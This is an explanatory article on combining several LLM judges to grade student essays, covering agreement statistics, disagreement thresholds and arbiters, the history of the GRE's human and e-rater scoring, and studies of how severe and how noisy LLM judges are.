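# Panels of LLM judges for grading written work: different priors, disagreement thresholds and arbiters

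## What is a panel of LLM judges, and what is it meant to fix?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, instructed to score a text, rank it against others, or pass or fail it. LLM judges now grade student essays, exam answers, research papers and the output of other models. A panel, which some papers call a jury or an ensemble, is two or more LLM judges whose verdicts on the same text are combined into one result. A single judge brings the same biases to every text it grades. A panel is meant to offset those biases, or at least expose them, by adding a judge with different ones.

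### How an LLM judge grades a text

An LLM judge works from a prompt, a rubric and the text to be graded. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) ran a typical set-up with 22 models. Each model was told to act as an expert essay rater and use only the rubric provided, then given the official scoring guide, followed by the essay. The models saw no graded examples first. Each had to return a whole-number score from 1 to 6 and a written rationale. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of human-scored argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10.

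In other designs, each judge gives a text several scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, each worth up to 200 points, for a total out of 1,000. A judge can also compare two texts and pick the better one. This works well for comparing chatbots but is awkward for a teacher, because a class of 30 essays makes 435 pairs and picking the better essay in a pair doesn't give either one a grade. The choice of scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, across several pooled benchmarks, models matched humans most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale.

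A language model picks its words partly by chance, so an LLM judge can give the same essay a 6 now and a 7 a minute later. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, but not always all of it.

### Reliability, validity and bias

Suppose trained readers agree on scores of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for three essays, and three LLM judges then grade each essay twice.

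| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge A | 2, then 2 | 4, then 4 | 6, then 6 |
| Judge B | 5, then 3 | 5, then 7 | 9, then 7 |
| Judge C | 8, then 8 | 4, then 4 | 6, then 6 |

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel gradings of the same text agree. Judges A and C are perfectly reliable, while B's scores change by two points between rounds. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so repeating the grading doesn't remove it. A always scores two points below the readers. B's errors cancel out, so its averages over the two rounds match the readers' scores of 4, 6 and 8.

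Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and here C fails badly. Its average over the three essays is 6, the same as the readers', and it gives the same scores every time, but it gives its highest score to Essay 1, the weakest. Essay 1 is also the longest, and C is in effect grading by length.

Anyone who checked only for consistency would pick A or C over B. This mistake is easy to make with real judges, because consistency is easy to achieve. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero, the scores became much more repeatable, but the harsh judges were still harsh, since no judge's average moved by more than 9 points in 1,000.

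Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "bias" more narrowly in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They apply it only to the influence of features unrelated to the task, such as a confident tone or pretty formatting. If a judge fails to notice that the square root of 36 is not 7, they count that as an error rather than a bias. The distinction helps diagnose why a judge went wrong, but both problems matter for a panel, since two judges can share a gap in knowledge as easily as a preference for confident prose.

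### The leanings that have names

Severity is how far a judge's scores lie, on average, below or above a reference such as trained human raters. Judge A consistently scores two points below the reference, so adding two points to each of its scores corrects the difference. Real judges can differ by more than a fifth of the scale, as they did on the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study.

Halo occurs when an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities, so that a fluent essay also gets a high mark for its argument. Human raters show it too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse.

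Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by models of its own family. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when that answer really is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by holding the answer fixed and comparing its author's ranking of it with those of outside judges. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the author's name removed only about eight per cent of the effect. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which used pairs of texts of equal quality, found that eight models favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three were close to neutral. Neither result comes from student essays, where self-preference is a concern mainly when a student has had help from a model.

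Length preference is a tendency to reward longer texts whatever their quality, and the evidence for it varies greatly with the kind of text. On the ASAP 2.0 essays, the models rewarded length less than the human raters did. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.42 for the median model and 0.73 for the human raters. On research papers, *MMReview* (2025) found that models' scores rose with manuscript length in a way that human reviewers' scores did not.

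Position preference is a judge's tendency to favour whatever appears in a certain place. A judge comparing two texts may favour the one it reads first or the one it reads last, and the usual remedy is to run the pair in both orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the problem also occurs when a judge sees a single text. They rotated the order in which the rubric listed its five score options, so a judge with no position preference should choose each place in the list 20 per cent of the time. On a set of stories, Gemma-3-27B chose the option listed last 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the option listed first.

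### Reading the agreement statistics

Raw agreement, the share of texts on which two raters give the same verdict, looks better than it should when one verdict dominates. Take two judges who each pass 90 essays out of 100 and who agree on 88 of them (84 passes and 4 fails). Two judges handing out 90 passes at random would already agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

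κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. The correction for chance can be large. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that a judge with "85% agreement" with humans had a kappa of about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, so chance may not explain the whole drop. When nearly every item belongs in one category, kappa can be very low even though the raters rarely disagree. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for a set of answer pairs on which human raters agreed 92% of the time.

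Plain kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 2 against a 9. For grades that is absurd, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in essay scoring, mends it by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance), with weight (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here i and j are the two raters' scores and K is the number of points on the scale. On a 1–10 scale, the penalty is 1/81 for a one-point gap and 9/81 for a three-point gap. Judge A has a QWK of 0.57 against the trained readers in the table above, Judge B has 0.84 in either round, and Judge C has −0.50. A common minimum for using automated scores in practice is 0.70, and two human raters on ASAP 2.0 reach about 0.745.

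One number cannot show how a judge errs. Judge A ranks the essays perfectly, so its correlation with the readers is 1.0 even though it fails people who ought to pass. QWK does drop when a judge is severe, but as Rangel and Davalos point out, it can be similar for a judge that shifts every score by a point and a judge that squeezes every score towards the middle, and only the shift can be corrected by adding or subtracting a constant. QWK also depends on the spread of scores and on the scale, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes, so values from different exams are hard to compare.

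Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. It is the natural statistic for a panel because it accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing scores, and lets the analyst choose how much a large gap should count. It can also compare a judge with itself. Between the two rounds in the table, alpha (with squared gaps) is 1.0 for Judges A and C and 0.55 for Judge B, which agrees best with the readers. Interpreting a high alpha therefore always requires knowing whose scores were compared. Agreement among judges, or between runs of one judge, is evidence about reliability, but assessing validity requires a comparison with something outside the panel.

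### The basic design

The two judges in the basic design should have different priors. A prior is a judge's existing tendency to score certain features of a text higher or lower, whether from its training or its instructions.

1. Both judges score the text independently, and neither sees the other's score.
2. The system takes the gap between the two scores and compares it with a disagreement threshold fixed in advance.
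3. If the gap is at or below the threshold, the final score is the average of the two.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the text goes to an arbiter, a further judge (model or human) whose decision is final.

For example, two LLM judges might grade a 600-word student essay arguing that a town should close its centre to cars. The essay reads well but relies on a single statistic about shop sales. One judge is instructed to give most weight to evidence, the other to clarity and style. They score from 1 to 10, and the disagreement threshold is 2. The evidence judge gives the essay 6, noting that one statistic is weak support, and the style judge gives it 7. The gap of 1 is below the threshold, so the essay gets the average, 6.5, without further review.

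Now suppose the evidence judge detects that the student has misread the statistic, which in the source describes a different town. It gives the essay 4, while the style judge, which gives little weight to sources, gives it 8. The four-point gap sends the essay to the arbiter, which checks the source, confirms the mistake, finds that the rest of the argument partly stands without the figure, and awards 5. A plain average would have given 6, but the source check matters more than the one-point difference.

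The first run used the same essay, with the same mistake in it, but neither judge spotted the mistake. Their scores were close, so the rule ended the grading there. A gap between scores can reveal a fault only when one judge sees it and the other misses it, and LLM judges may well miss the same faults.

The design varies between working systems. For example, the jury module in *LLM-FACETS*, an open-source evaluation tool (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), takes any number of judges and reports the mean or median of their scores along with the standard deviation. It treats a wide spread as a sign that the assessment is contested. The module has no built-in arbiter, so the user reads the judges' rationales and decides.

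### Three separate hopes

A panel is meant to reduce random noise, reduce bias, and flag scores that shouldn't be trusted. It can do one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Averaging easily reduces noise. If each judge's random error has a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are unrelated, the average of two judges has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The gain can be measured by grading the same texts repeatedly and seeing how much the results vary. A panel should be compared with a single judge called just as many times, because averaging two calls to one model also reduces noise. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes this comparison on simulated ratings of short written requests by learners of English. On a scale where 1 means that the scores order the texts without error, one call to one model reaches 0.74, five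 calls to that model reach 0.78, and one call to each of three models reaches 0.87. The extra calls to one model help little because the largest source of error is that the models differ over particular texts, and repeating one model doesn't reduce that error. Kishore chose the sizes of the errors, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure any actual model. On Sunkavalli's real essays, nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough on a single call to pass a common reliability threshold, so repeating calls could improve little.

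Bias is harder to fix, because averaging cancels it only when the judges lean in opposite directions. If one judge scores two points too low and another scores one point too high, their average is half a point too low. If the second judge instead scores one point too low, the average is a point and a half too low, which is worse than using the second judge alone. Agreement within the panel can't show which way the judges lean, so the evidence has to come from outside, either from trained human raters or from pairs of texts that differ only in some irrelevant feature. Even human scores may not be enough if they are used only to check overall agreement. Kishore built a preference for length into the simulated judges, and the averaged panel still passed the usual checks against human raters. The preference showed up only when Kishore tested whether the gap between panel and human scores grew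 with the length of the text.

Treating a large gap between judges' scores as a warning assumes that the texts with large gaps are also the ones whose scores are most wrong. This can be tested by sorting texts by gap and comparing the errors above the threshold with those below. Making the judges agree more is no substitute for this test. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took a panel of five judges from three companies, found the parts of the rubric on which the judges differed most, and had one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. On news summaries, which are closer to written work than chatbot replies but still short, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. A threshold rule using the rewritten rubric would presumably have sent fewer summaries to an arbiter, with final scores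 no closer to the experts' than before.

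## Where do score-gap rules and third readers come from?

Before anyone used an LLM as a judge, organizers of large exams were already averaging two readers' scores when they were close and sending the work to a third reader when they were far apart. They developed this rule for human readers, then adapted it when a computer program took over part of the scoring. Most of the research behind it used student essays, but the raters were people or older scoring software, not LLMs.

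### Two readers and a permitted gap

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, found that one essay read by one person doesn't produce a reliable score. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes the remedy as at least two essays from each test taker and at least two readers for each essay. Human readers differ in severity, their standards drift over time, and some avoid the ends of the scale. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) gives such errors as the reason tests for admissions or licensing typically use more than one reader.

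As of 2005, two trained readers scored each GRE essay on a six-point scale. If their scores differed by no more than one point, ETS averaged them, so a 4 and a 5 became a 4.5. If they differed by more, as with a 3 and a 5, a third reader scored the essay and ETS averaged the two closest scores.

The one-point allowance matches a practice described in *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* (2000). For many writing tests, agencies reported how often two readers agreed exactly or within one point. That allowance is generous on a six-point scale. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students in which two human readers came within one point of each other 99% of the time. At that rate, only about one essay in a hundred would have gone to a third reader.

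### How much does a third reading help?

Adjudication helped very little in Pennsylvania's school writing test. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, used four essays from each of more than 1,500 students. Two separate teams of three scorers read every essay, so Hill could apply a rule to each team's scores and see how often the teams reached the same result.

Under the strictest rule, the third scorer read every paper on which the first two disagreed about any of five qualities, which was 79% of the papers. The correlation between the two teams' totals stayed at 0.85, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%.

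Hill then tried a narrower rule that added a third scorer only when one of the first two passed a paper and the other failed it. This cut rereading to 18% of papers, and the teams still reached opposite results on 13%. Judging each student on three essays reduced disagreement much more, to 8–9% of students, with or without rereading. A likely reason is that the third scorer made the same kinds of error as the first two, while extra essays gave every scorer more evidence about the student.

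The gap between readers may also be a poor guide to which scores are wrong. In *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments*, Wind and Walker (2021) simulated students who answered multiple-choice questions and wrote an essay. Some of the essay scores were out of line with the student's other results. Selecting essays by this mismatch improved scores more than selecting them by rater disagreement, which helped only about a third of the affected students. A panel grading a single essay can't use this check because it has no other results to compare the score with.

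A gap rule also treats students equally only if every text has two scores. American state tests commonly give a second reading to only 10–20% of written answers, to measure consistency. Palermo argues in *The Quest for Consistency* that correcting discrepancies in that sample is unfair to everyone outside it. Palermo imagines two students with answers of similar quality. One answer falls in the sample, gets a 0 and a 1, and ends up with a 1 after a supervisor's review. The other gets a single 0, which stands. But paying people for a second reading of every text is expensive. GRE test takers wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012 alone, by Zhang's count.

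### The check-score model

ETS responded by developing e-rater, a program that scores an essay in seconds. The version in use in 2005 measured about ten features, such as grammatical errors, vocabulary level, repeated words, and whether the essay had a recognisable thesis and conclusion. Its developers weighted the features so that the total would predict human scores as closely as possible. The program could not directly assess the quality of an argument or check whether a claim was true.

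According to Syvum's *Scoring Information for GMAT Analytical Writing*, a test-preparation page, the GMAT business-school test had relied entirely on human graders until 1999, when it moved to one human and e-rater. The GRE followed in 2008 with a more cautious arrangement, the check-score model. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, set out how it worked:

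1. One human reader scored the essay, and e-rater scored it in the background.
2. If the two scores agreed, the human score stood.
3. If they disagreed, a second human read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores.
4. If the two humans differed by more than a point, another human read it.

The e-rater score never entered the grade. It only determined whether a second person read the essay.

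"Agreed" meant the scores were no more than half a point apart. Some ETS accounts instead describe an exact match between the human score and the rounded e-rater score. The two versions are nearly identical because human readers gave whole numbers. Under either, a human 4 would agree with an e-rater score of 3.6, which rounds to 4, but not with 3.4.

Brent Bridgeman of ETS had tested the idea in 2004 on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing section twice. The yardstick was each person's final score from one sitting, which came from at least four human readings. Bridgeman then calculated a score from the other sitting in four ways and counted how often each came close to the yardstick. Monaghan and Bridgeman give these results:

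| Readers per essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human and e-rater, both counted | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Giving every essay a second human reader raised agreement within half a point by 3.7 percentage points. The check achieved 2.6 of those points with a second human reader only about 15% of the time. All the differences are small, partly because people wrote different essays at the two sittings, so even perfect readers would not have given identical scores. The test also used human scores as its standard, so it could not reveal a bias that human readers shared.

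Counting the e-rater score gave the best result in the table. Zhang calls this contributory scoring and calls the check model confirmatory scoring. If a human gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.4, the grade is 4 under the check model and 4.2 under a contributory model with equal weights. Contributory scoring can also add another human rater when the gap between the two scores is too large. In 2013, ETS used contributory scoring for the TOEFL iBT, its test of English for non-native speakers, and the check model for the GRE.

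The GRE appears to have changed since. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) compared six ways of computing the score and argued for replacing the check with a contributory model. Two test-preparation companies describe such a rule. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* says the writing score averages human and machine ratings, and Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* adds that a second human score replaces the e-rater score when the first human and e-rater do not closely agree. ETS's current page for test takers, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, confirms that essays receive an e-rater score but gives neither the permitted gap nor the number of human readers.

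### What the threshold did for groups that e-rater misjudged

ETS had first studied whether e-rater could replace one of the two human readers. On more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, its average scores almost matched the human averages. But e-rater scored some essays by test takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than humans did, and some essays by African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower.

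In a separate sample, essays by test takers from mainland China that took a position on an issue averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers. The difference was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, where people speak the same language. The researchers suspected that the gap arose because coaching schools on the mainland had students memorise long passages of correct but generic English, which human readers marked down as off-topic and e-rater did not.

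In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (2014), Ramineni, Williamson and Weng had five experts rescore about 400 of the essays on which e-rater and humans differed most. They concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content.

These differences led ETS to choose the half-point gap and to keep the e-rater score out of the grade. Under the one-point gap it allowed between humans, an essay with a human score of 3 and an e-rater score of 3.9 would have passed without a second human reading. With the half-point gap, no group showed a difference large enough to raise concern, but many more essays needed second readings than in Bridgeman's test. ETS expected 41% of essays on an issue, and 47% of essays analysing someone else's argument, to need more than one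 human score. In a later review, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) concluded that the check and its thresholds had prevented the differences from harming examinees' scores.

Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the check model by biasing e-rater to simulate training on a less able group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before. Presumably the biased scores differed from the first reader's more often, so more essays received a second human reading.

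This protection is incomplete. Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4 because it is long. If the first reader correctly gives it a 3, a second human reads the essay. If the first reader is too generous and also gives it a 4, the scores agree and the essay wrongly gets a 4. Still, bias in e-rater mostly led to extra readings at ETS and did not directly change anyone's grade. The basic panel of two LLM judges lacks this safeguard. If one judge scores a group of students a point too high and the gap stays below the threshold, averaging raises each of those students' scores by half a point.

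### Four ways to resolve a gap

Suppose readers score essays on a six-point scale, the pass mark is 4, and two readers' scores may differ by at most one point. The first two readers give an essay 2 and 4, so a third reader scores it and gives it 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all three scores | (2 + 4 + 5) / 3 | 3.67 | Fail |
| Average the closest two | (4 + 5) / 2 | 4.5 | Pass |
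| Let the third reader, an expert, decide | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Have the first two readers discuss it | They settle on a joint score, with no third reader | 3 if they split the difference | Fail |

Averaging all three scores uses every reading, but one badly mistaken score can change the grade a lot. Averaging the closest two removes the odd score, which helps if the reader who gave the 2 was careless, but not if that reader alone noticed that the essay misrepresented its source. The rule also needs a tie-break. If the third reader had given a 3, it would have been equally close to the 2 and the 4, and the grade could have been 2.5 or 3.5. Some of the rules Hill tested used the two highest scores instead, which settles the tie in the student's favour.

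When the expert's score replaces the others, the order of the readings matters. If the first two readers had given 2 and 5 and the expert 4, the grade would be 4 instead of 5, but both kinds of average would stay the same. If the first two had given 4 and 5, there would have been no third reader, and the grade would be 4.5.

Under the GRE's check model, the same scores would have been handled differently. If a human gave the 2 and e-rater the 4, a second human would read the essay. If that person gave it a 5, the two human scores would be three points apart, so a third human would have to read it. E-rater's 4 would not count toward the grade.

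*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* explains that discussion between raters is popular where money is short because it needs no third reader. In some systems it is the normal way to reach a grade. Lindhardsen (2020), in *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment*, recorded experienced raters as they deliberated over final scores for student writing. Ahmadi's *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* reports that research on whether discussion resolves discrepancies well has given mixed results. The study itself followed five raters of spoken English and found discussion useful as training because it helped them rate more quickly and confidently.

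Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common methods of resolving disagreements between raters, taken from a national survey of testing agencies. Some methods were associated with higher reliability than others, though they warned that some of the apparent reliability might be artificial. The choice of method could also change the percentage of papers that passed.

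The example shows how a rule can inflate measured reliability. After the closest-two rule drops the 2, the remaining scores are 4 and 5. An agency that calculated agreement from those two would count the essay as a case of agreement, although the three readers' scores spanned half the scale. Calculating agreement from the original scores avoids this.

### A second opinion of a different kind

The check model compared scores produced in two very different ways. Ramineni and Williamson found that human readers seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) likewise describe human rating as repeatedly interpreting a text and judging it against criteria, expectations or other texts. Zhang recounts an early experiment in which e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs. Human readers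 gave the same essay the lowest possible score, so a gap rule would have flagged it. The two scores were not wholly independent, however, because e-rater's developers fitted it to human scores, so it could inherit human biases.

An all-LLM panel may lack the difference between human and machine readers, even when its judges have different instructions. In research on AI-assisted writing, ETS found that AI-generated essays did very well on language features even when their ideas were limited, and that e-rater scored them higher than human raters did. When a human reads first, that gap can trigger a second reading. Two LLM judges may both overrate polished language, in which case their scores would not differ enough to trigger another reading.

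## How far apart are single LLM judges on the same essay?

LLM judges that rank essays about equally well can still give the same essay very different scores. Sunkavalli measured this by having 12 judges score the same essays three times each, which made it possible to separate a judge's overall severity from its random variation and from its tendency to score particular essays unusually high or low.

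### Twelve judges, one set of essays

The audit covered 2,377 essays, of which 977 were the Brazilian practice essays, written in Portuguese, and 1,400 came from ASAP, an older American collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. The judges came from four developers and used one rubric prompt per language for the Brazilian essays and for each American essay set. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data to prevent cherry-picking, but no outside body time-stamped the plan.

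On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. That puts 219 points, on a 1,000-point scale, between the most lenient judge and the harshest. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Six of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | Gap from human scores, Brazilian essays (points) | Correlation with human scores, Brazilian essays | Gap from human scores, ASAP (% of scale) |
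|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

The Brazilian human scores are a weak basis for calling any one judge too harsh. They come from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. The 219-point spread is between the LLM judges, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

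A model's severity can vary with the essays and the prompt. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but on ASAP it scored well below the trained raters. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the judges from harsh to lenient barely changed for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more for the English one (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed some judges' severity a lot, in one case by 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

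### Why correlation cannot reveal severity

Pearson correlation, the kind in the table, begins by subtracting each rater's own average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human score for an essay, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the essays. If a judge takes 189 points off every essay, y and ȳ both fall by 189, so y − ȳ stays the same and the correlation r doesn't change. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can therefore both have a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores while their average scores differ by 149 points.

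Judges with equal QWKs can also differ in severity. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a QWK of 0.36 on the Brazilian essays, but their average scores differed by 71 points.

Sunkavalli expected that correcting each judge for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans, but the test didn't show this. The largest change in order involved a QWK difference of 0.029, and chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test could therefore have missed a small effect. Still, there is plenty of evidence here that severity will mislead someone who uses the scores as grades, but none that it will mislead someone who uses QWK to choose between judges.

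### Are human raters any closer together?

On ASAP, the two human raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the essay set. The 11 LLM judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale (a twelfth model became unavailable before the English scoring began). Part of that contrast arises because the range across 11 judges tends to be wider than the difference between two raters. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. However, the human raters had been trained, while the judges had only a rubric.

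LLMs may score more alike when they receive graded examples. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), seven models received the rubric and sample responses for an American exam in Chinese, then scored 120 texts by 30 students. The models differed less in severity than the two human raters did. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) extended the comparison to ten models and estimated severity after adjusting for student ability and task difficulty. Eight of the ten differed no more than the two humans did. The worst outlier, Gemini 2.0, gave one set of stories an average of 2.0 out of 6, while the humans gave averages of 3.2 and 3.7. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper, also reports that LLM scoring matched a human expert's overall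 severity on an English assessment.

Two human raters are too few to show how much human severity varies, and the models in both Chinese-exam studies are now old. The models were similarly severe, but they disagreed more than humans did about which students were better. Song and colleagues estimated how consistently two raters would rank students who each wrote four texts, and the figure was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for LLMs.

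### Splitting up the differences

Sunkavalli used generalizability theory, the method in that study's title, to divide the variation in the Brazilian essays' scores among its sources. Each figure is a variance, the square of a standard deviation in points.

| Source | Variance | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and prompt | 14,552 | Some essays and topics get higher scores from the judges as a group |
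| Judge | 4,048 | Some judges are harsher overall |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | A judge is harsher on certain topics |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | A judge rates a particular essay higher or lower than its usual severity would predict |
| Repetition | 1,877 | A judge gives the same essay a different score next time |

Suppose a school picks one of these judges at random and calls it once per essay. The first row is what the school wants to measure, and the other four add up to 9,641 of error. The dependability of an absolute score is the share of the total variance that comes from the essays:

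14,552 / (14,552 + 9,641) = 0.60

Calling the same judge three times and averaging divides only the repetition variance by three:

14,552 / (14,552 + 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877/3) = 0.63

Calling three different judges once each costs the same number of calls but divides all the error by three:

14,552 / (14,552 + 9,641/3) = 0.82

Even unlimited calls to one judge would reach only 0.65, while one call to each of two judges gives 0.75. The standard deviation of the error is about 98 points for a single call, 92 for three calls to one judge and 57 for one call to each of three judges.

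If only the ranking of the essays matters and the same judges score all of them, severity doesn't count as error, because it shifts every essay's score equally. Dependability is then 0.72 for one call, 0.78 for five calls to one judge and 0.89 for one call to each of three judges. These figures are close to those in Kishore's simulation, so its invented error sizes were realistic for at least one set of real essays.

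All these figures measure agreement with the population of LLM judges, not with human judgement. A dependability of 0.82 means that another three judges drawn from the same population would probably give similar scores, but those scores can still be wrong. The 12 judges together averaged about 88 points below the human scores, and averaging across judges would not remove that gap. They are also only loosely a "population", because six of them were versions of Claude.

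The nine judges that passed a reliability threshold on a single call did so on an easier test, which measured only whether the same judge would repeat its score and didn't account for severity. To assess accuracy on ASAP, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained raters. The judge's error was smaller than that difference on one essay set and larger on three.

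### How noisy is one judge?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured only how consistently a judge repeats its own verdicts. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The tasks included writing, coding and mathematics, but no student essays. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. About half the questions produced almost no such reversals, while the rest averaged nearly 24%. The order of the two answers changed between runs, so some reversals may reflect a preference for the answer in a particular position rather than chance.

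Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Repeated voting also helped, but the majority needed 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, and on the hardest questions even 50 votes weren't enough.

The models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in these scores to noise. On the Brazilian essays, repetition accounted for only 7.8%. The judges in the two studies probably differed less than those percentages suggest, because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4. Their quality varied little, so noise made up a larger share of the variance. A judge's repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale, compared with 43 points out of 1,000 on the Brazilian essays. Noise of this size has little effect on the overall ranking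 of essays that range from poor to excellent, but it matters a good deal to a student half a point from a pass.

In Sunkavalli's audit, temperature zero removed between 38% and 100% of the repetition variance, depending on the judge.

### Which essays do LLMs over-score and under-score?

LLMs tend to give short, thin essays higher scores than people do, and long, well-developed essays lower scores. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human raters on two sets of ASAP essays and a collection by university students learning English, then read the essays with the largest gaps. The essays the models over-scored were often readable but short, with little support for their claims, and the models gave them credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar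 checker could detect, usually in spelling. The models often took marks off and mentioned such errors in their feedback.

Mathew and colleagues suggest that people forgive small errors when the argument is good, but they note that existing data aren't enough to test this. Trait scores fit the idea. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had Llama 3.1 70B score essays by English learners on six traits, each from 1 to 5. Its scores averaged 1.04 points below the human raters' scores on grammar and 1.05 below on conventions such as punctuation, but only 0.12 below on cohesion.

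Newer models show the same pattern with length. On ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos found that the median model over-scored the shortest fifth of essays by 0.52 points out of 6 and under-scored the longest fifth by 0.78. At least two-thirds of the models were off by two points or more on 36 essays. They under-scored 24 of these, which had a median length of 674 words, about twice the usual length. The models may not be at fault, because human scores on these essays followed length closely, and some of that may be human bias.

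LLMs also use the ends of the scale less often than people do. In the same study, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people scored 6, and an average of 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

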